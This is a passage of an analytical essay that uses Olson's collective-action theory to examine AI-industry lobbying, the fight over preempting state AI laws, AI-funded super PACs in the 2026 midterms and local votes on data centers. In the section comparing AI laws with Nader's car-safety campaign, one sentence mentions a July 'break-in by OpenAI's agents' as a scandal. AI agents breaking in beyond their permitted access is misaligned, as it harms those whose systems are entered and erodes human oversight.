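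Olson's theory fits this group well because a handful of very rich donors can pay for a campaign that would benefit every company that dislikes state rules, including those that gave nothing. Meta has also set aside $65 million of its own to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is nearly eleven times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter.

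The theory is less helpful if we treat the industry as one group. Anthropic and the donors to Leading the Future are paying to elect candidates with opposing views. Companies that build AI models may also want the law to put duties on the businesses that use the models, while those businesses may want the duties to fall on the builders. A rule can also be valuable to one company because it hurts another. Callander warned that established companies might lobby for technical standards that suited their own methods and held back newcomers. Earle reported that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of wanting regulation for a similar reason. Such a law is not an inclusive good, and rivals have good reason to fight over it.

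Callander saw an advantage in such divisions. Companies that lobby against one another have a reason to reveal what they know about the technology, which may help lawmakers write better rules. The public could then benefit without organizing, at least on issues where some company wants what the public wants.

### Influence beyond lobbying

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 about how companies influenced American AI policy. They showed the experts a list of possible methods and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in nine.

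The experts described several ways companies set the agenda. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and steered discussion towards technical details that outsiders found hard to dispute. They also published voluntary safety policies, which lawmakers might adopt as a starting point for regulation. A company can do all this without coordinating with its rivals, who also benefit if the argument succeeds.

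None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, and a sample of 17 can't show how common these practices were. Their answers also reflect early 2024, when only four considered donations an important method, although a fifth expected them to become one. Most did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, by which Wei and colleagues meant that industry influence had produced policies against the public interest.

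Press reports show a wider range of methods. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "capture mechanisms" and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. These include lobbying and bribery, but also sponsoring events, exaggerating what AI can do and complaining publicly about unfair rules. The most common justification for industry positions, found in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

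The choice of articles strongly affected the results. The researchers took 25 from a collection that they and their colleagues had built around the subject of capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set but only 3 per cent of the second. Classification was also difficult, and the two people who read each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for just 21 of the 100 before they discussed their answers. The 249 instances show what companies and governments reportedly did. They do not show how often it changed a law, because Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

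Some industry influence may improve the law. Companies know more than anyone else about how their models work. The Center for AI Policy accused large technology companies of trying to block all mandatory safeguards, but agreed that they could help lawmakers avoid needless burdens. However, the companies with this knowledge also have a stake in the rules. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean that experts with industry ties had weakened good rules or that they had helped lawmakers recognize bad ones.

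AI companies also have an advantage in expertise. They acquire technical knowledge while building products and can use it in politics at little extra cost. This resembles what Olson described in his by-product theory, though he applied the theory to membership organizations. A consumer group has to raise money to hire people with the same knowledge.

### The fight over state AI laws

The campaign to have federal law override state AI laws is a test of how much this money and organization can achieve. The issue dominated AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), while Congress considered adding an override to the Republicans' tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the provision before the bill became law in July. Republican lawmakers tried again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan,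 2025).

The Trump administration also wanted to get rid of state AI laws. The president signed an executive order against them, and the White House gave Congress a four-page list of priorities for a national law. But in April 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* still described the defeat of state AI laws as "a distant goal," because neither federal agencies nor lawmakers had made much progress.

The most ambitious attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. One safety group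 complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Congress had still not settled the matter by autumn. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while states continued to act on their own. Florida, for example, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The midterm elections did not end the patchwork of state laws either, though Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought they could lead to a federal standard.

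Money and organization help explain why the proposal kept coming back. Its supporters could pay for lobbyists and campaigns year after year, and they did not have to reorganize from scratch after a defeat. They may also have influenced what Congress was willing to discuss. By June 2026 a Democrat was co-sponsoring a freeze on state laws, although the draft included audits, which suggests that its sponsors did not expect to pass an override without offering something in return.

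But the better-funded side did not get its law. One reason is that its opponents were already organized. Unions and consumer groups had staff and members, and state officials had their own powers to defend. The opponents also had an advantage in Congress, where a bill must pass both chambers and a determined minority can often stop it. The same obstacles have helped AI companies avoid binding federal safety rules, so it is hard to tell how much of their success in Washington comes from lobbying and how much from the difficulty of passing any law.

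## How did supporters of AI regulation get organized, and what have they achieved?

The people who would benefit from stricter AI laws are a latent group in Olson's sense, since there are too many of them for one person's contribution to matter. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). On Olson's account, such worry alone would not lead people to organize. But super PACs that favour stronger regulation spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterm elections, compared with $27.9 million by those that favour lighter regulation (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

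### Patrons and unions

A rich donor can fund a group that would otherwise have to collect a few dollars each from thousands of potential free riders. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed national associations for *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) and found that most citizen groups had started with money from patrons, such as foundations, wealthy individuals and government agencies.

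Supporters of AI regulation have several funders. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to AI executives, has funded AI safety groups for years (Curi, *AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026). The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds the super PAC You Can Push Back. It spent $977,000 to help Manny Rutinel, the sponsor of a Colorado AI law, win a Democratic primary for Congress (White, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026).

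Another group, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Gage lists AI workers and unions of teachers and professors among the group's donors. Olson's by-product theory explains the unions' donations, because teachers join mainly for help with pay and working conditions.

Walker's finding explains how a group can do without thousands of paying members, but not why patrons pay. Suppose an AI law is worth a total of $100 billion to 330 million Americans, or about $300 each. A patron who spends $1 million to get it passed receives the same $300 as everyone else, so the patron must have some other reason to pay.

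### Conviction

Olson admitted that his theory worked poorly for moral causes, with a possible exception for people who expect an enormous benefit from success. Some advocates of AI safety expect such a benefit because they think advanced AI could kill everyone. If a donor values each life at $10 million, a $1,000 donation is worthwhile for the donor's own survival only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least one in 10,000, which is hardly plausible. If the donor cares equally about eight billion other people, a cut of about one in 80 trillion is enough. But nobody can measure such a small effect, so this reasoning could justify almost any donation.

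Some donors told Curi that they gave mainly because they feared industry money would silence candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, decided to give after seeing the early fundraising of the industry super PAC Leading the Future. He is active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time.

Social pressure may also help, since many AI researchers know one another. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside the company. Some OpenAI employees had already given to Alex Bores, a candidate whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat. A partial count in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows 21 contributions to Bores from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500, and 56 from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000.

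### Why Anthropic pays

Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, which is technically a nonprofit, not a super PAC. The Texas Tribune (2026) described two super PACs as aligned with it: Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs leaves it freer to raise money for campaigns. The public also knows little about the other funders, whom The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* called "less clear."

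Anthropic may be acting out of public spirit. Its founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, and it has supported laws that would apply to its own models. A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy told The New Republic that candidates who champion AI guardrails "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech."

The company also has commercial reasons to favour regulation. A law requiring safety work costs a company that already does it less than it costs rivals that don't. White said the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic," according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

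Both motives would lead to the same donations, so we can't tell from them which is stronger. Support for a rule that cost Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of public spirit. If the commercial motive is enough, Olson's theory can explain the case, because one company gains more from regulation than it pays to promote it, and the public benefits for free. But the public can rely on such a patron only where their interests coincide. They may not coincide on data centers, which Anthropic needs as much as its rivals do.

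### The race for New York's 12th District

Bores was a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would make major AI developers report dangerous incidents to the state. When he ran for Congress in the June 2026 Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One advertisement from Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big called Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests.

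Reports disagree about how much Public First's super PACs spent for Bores. Stan puts it at about $15 million, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* at roughly $13 million. Federal records support the lower figure, since Sledge used them to calculate a total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers every group that supported Bores because of AI regulation, including Larsen's super PAC and Dream NYC, which drew on staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

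Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Leading the Future had kept the candidate it had targeted out of Congress, but Lasher promised much the same policies. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On election night he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

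The AI money may not have decided the race. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of victory. Calvin has an interest in saying so, and the larger sum other groups spent supporting Bores could also explain his rise.

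Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians than about one seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks spent partly to send signals to other politicians. But in Utah, Doug Fiefia ignored White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI money and won a state Senate race. It is hard to know how well the threat worked, because politicians who decide to keep quiet about AI leave no record of that decision.

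### Safer seats and different totals

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Shortly before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won and only one had lost. That record is weak evidence of influence if the group mostly picks candidates who would win anyway.

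Both networks' advertisements also largely avoided AI, as Curi noted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (2026). The networks evidently thought other issues would move more voters. Blue Rose Research had found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

Published totals for AI election spending vary because they cover different groups and dates:

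| What the total covers | Published in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI super PACs on both sides (Rogelberg) | 26 June | more than $50 million |
| Safety groups and individual donors who favour regulation (Curi) | 14 October | $48 million |
| The two main networks, primaries only (Sledge) | 29 October | $50.7 million |
| AI super PACs in 68 congressional races (Stan) | 5 November | $79 million |
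| AI-focused super PACs on both sides (Gage) | 6 November | $72.3 million |

The Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million is much higher because it counts what donors gave, including money that groups had not spent or did not have to disclose spending. Estimates differ even for a single candidate, with the AI industry's support for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, put at between $3.2 million and $4.8 million. But both Rogelberg and Gage found that groups favouring stronger regulation had spent more than their opponents.

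### The November results

Leading the Future's network entered three competitive general-election races and lost all three, according to Gage. Graham, its biggest bet, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." In October, before these defeats, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Party seems to have mattered more than money in Public First's results. The network backed Democrats and Republicans for the same cause, but its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

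Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates directly over AI. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so only ten candidates were involved. Nine were Republicans, who might have lost anyway because of the swing against their party. That swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

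Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records favourable to AI. That would be good evidence of a backlash only if Republicans with such records lost more often than other Republicans in similar districts, and Newsweek did not make that comparison.

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, but more cited other issues, including corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which would have had reason to claim a bigger victory. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also doubted that AI had decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

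The election may still help supporters of regulation. Hashim thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and Rijo (2026) reported in *Democrats win Congress* that the result had upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. If so, the groups gained a friendlier Congress mainly through a Democratic victory they did little to cause.

### Data centers on the ballot

Opponents of AI had a much clearer success in local votes. On the same day, 41 local measures in ten states proposed restrictions on data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters went against the industry in 40 of them, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception.

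A data center can impose concentrated costs on the people who live near it. If noise and traffic would take $20,000 off the value of each of 500 homes, each owner has good reason to spend an evening at a council meeting, and the neighbours may notice who stays away. These owners are closer to Olson's intermediate group than to a latent one.

This explanation does not cover everything that voters disliked. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. A data center can raise electricity bills across a whole region, where each customer has only a small stake. But the ballot measures made it easy to act on that stake, since a resident who was already voting only had to mark one more box.

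Somebody still had to organize the opposition, and Black environmental organizers had fought data centers for years, according to Mahoney (2026), *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents are more likely to force a vote where they are already strong, so a 40 to 1 result probably overstates how often they would win elsewhere. But the local votes are better evidence of opposition to the industry than the congressional races are, because voters were deciding only on data centers.

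### Do concentrated interests usually win?

Several scholars have argued that organization matters less than Olson thought, or matters for different reasons. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited, the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. If a few benefit and many bear the costs, he expected the few to win, much as Olson did. If many benefit and a few bear the costs, the few have the stronger reason to organize, but they can lose to a political entrepreneur who arouses the public, often after a scandal or disaster. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars is the classic example. If both costs and benefits are concentrated, organized groups fight each other.

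A law that makes a few AI companies pay for everyone's safety resembles the car safety laws Nader campaigned for. Bores tried to take on a role like Nader's, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July provided a scandal. The dispute over data centers is more like a fight between organized groups, because neighbours and developers both have a lot to lose.

In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), a study of consumer policy in Europe and the United States, Gunnar Trumbull argued that diffuse interests often win because policymakers see them as legitimate but suspect industry of serving itself. Companies therefore need allies who can connect their aims to a wider public interest, and they may form coalitions with activists and regulators. Anthropic's support for safety groups can be read as such a coalition. But a company's money can make its allies look less legitimate, as when Lasher treated Anthropic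 and OpenAI as two versions of the same problem.

Susanne Lohmann agreed with Olson that special interests often win, but her explanation does not depend on lobbying. In *An Information Rationale for the Power of Special Interests* (1998), she argued that politicians favour the groups that watch them most closely. Monitoring a politician takes effort, and voters with a small stake would rather leave it to others. This free riding keeps large groups badly informed, so a politician can win more votes by pleasing a small group that pays attention than by pleasing a large one.

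Her argument helps explain why the industry did so badly on data centers. Residents could picture a proposed building and knew from the ballot exactly what they were deciding. Few voters could follow an amendment that changes which AI models a safety law covers.

A defender of Olson can therefore reply that elections make diffuse interests look stronger than they are. Elections happen every two years, while companies lobby throughout the year and can keep pressing officials after a law has passed, when agencies write the detailed rules. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. This argument applies best to voters who opposed a data center and then stopped being involved, and less well to AI safety groups, which have permanent staff and patrons and can also follow the details of legislation.

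### Is AI safety itself a special interest?

Those advantages also expose AI safety groups to the charge that they are themselves a small, well-funded interest. Curi reported that Trump's allies have attacked Anthropic and safety advocates with links to effective altruism. The charge is partly fair, because a few foundations, companies and rich individuals supply much of the money, and many of them have ties to the industry they want to regulate.

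The groups have few donors, but that does not prove they seek private gain. Eliosoff has no obvious way to profit from stricter AI laws, and OpenAI employees who support such laws may reduce the value of their own shares. Anthropic's interests are harder to separate from its principles, for the reasons given earlier.

A better objection is that patrons choose which public concerns get an organization. Gage distinguishes safety groups, which mainly fear catastrophe from advanced AI, from populist groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which object more to who controls the technology. Many voters worry about jobs and electricity bills. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction may pay for lobbyists to work on tests for dangerous models but not on those concerns. Voters cannot easily correct this because they do not fund the groups and so have no money to withdraw.
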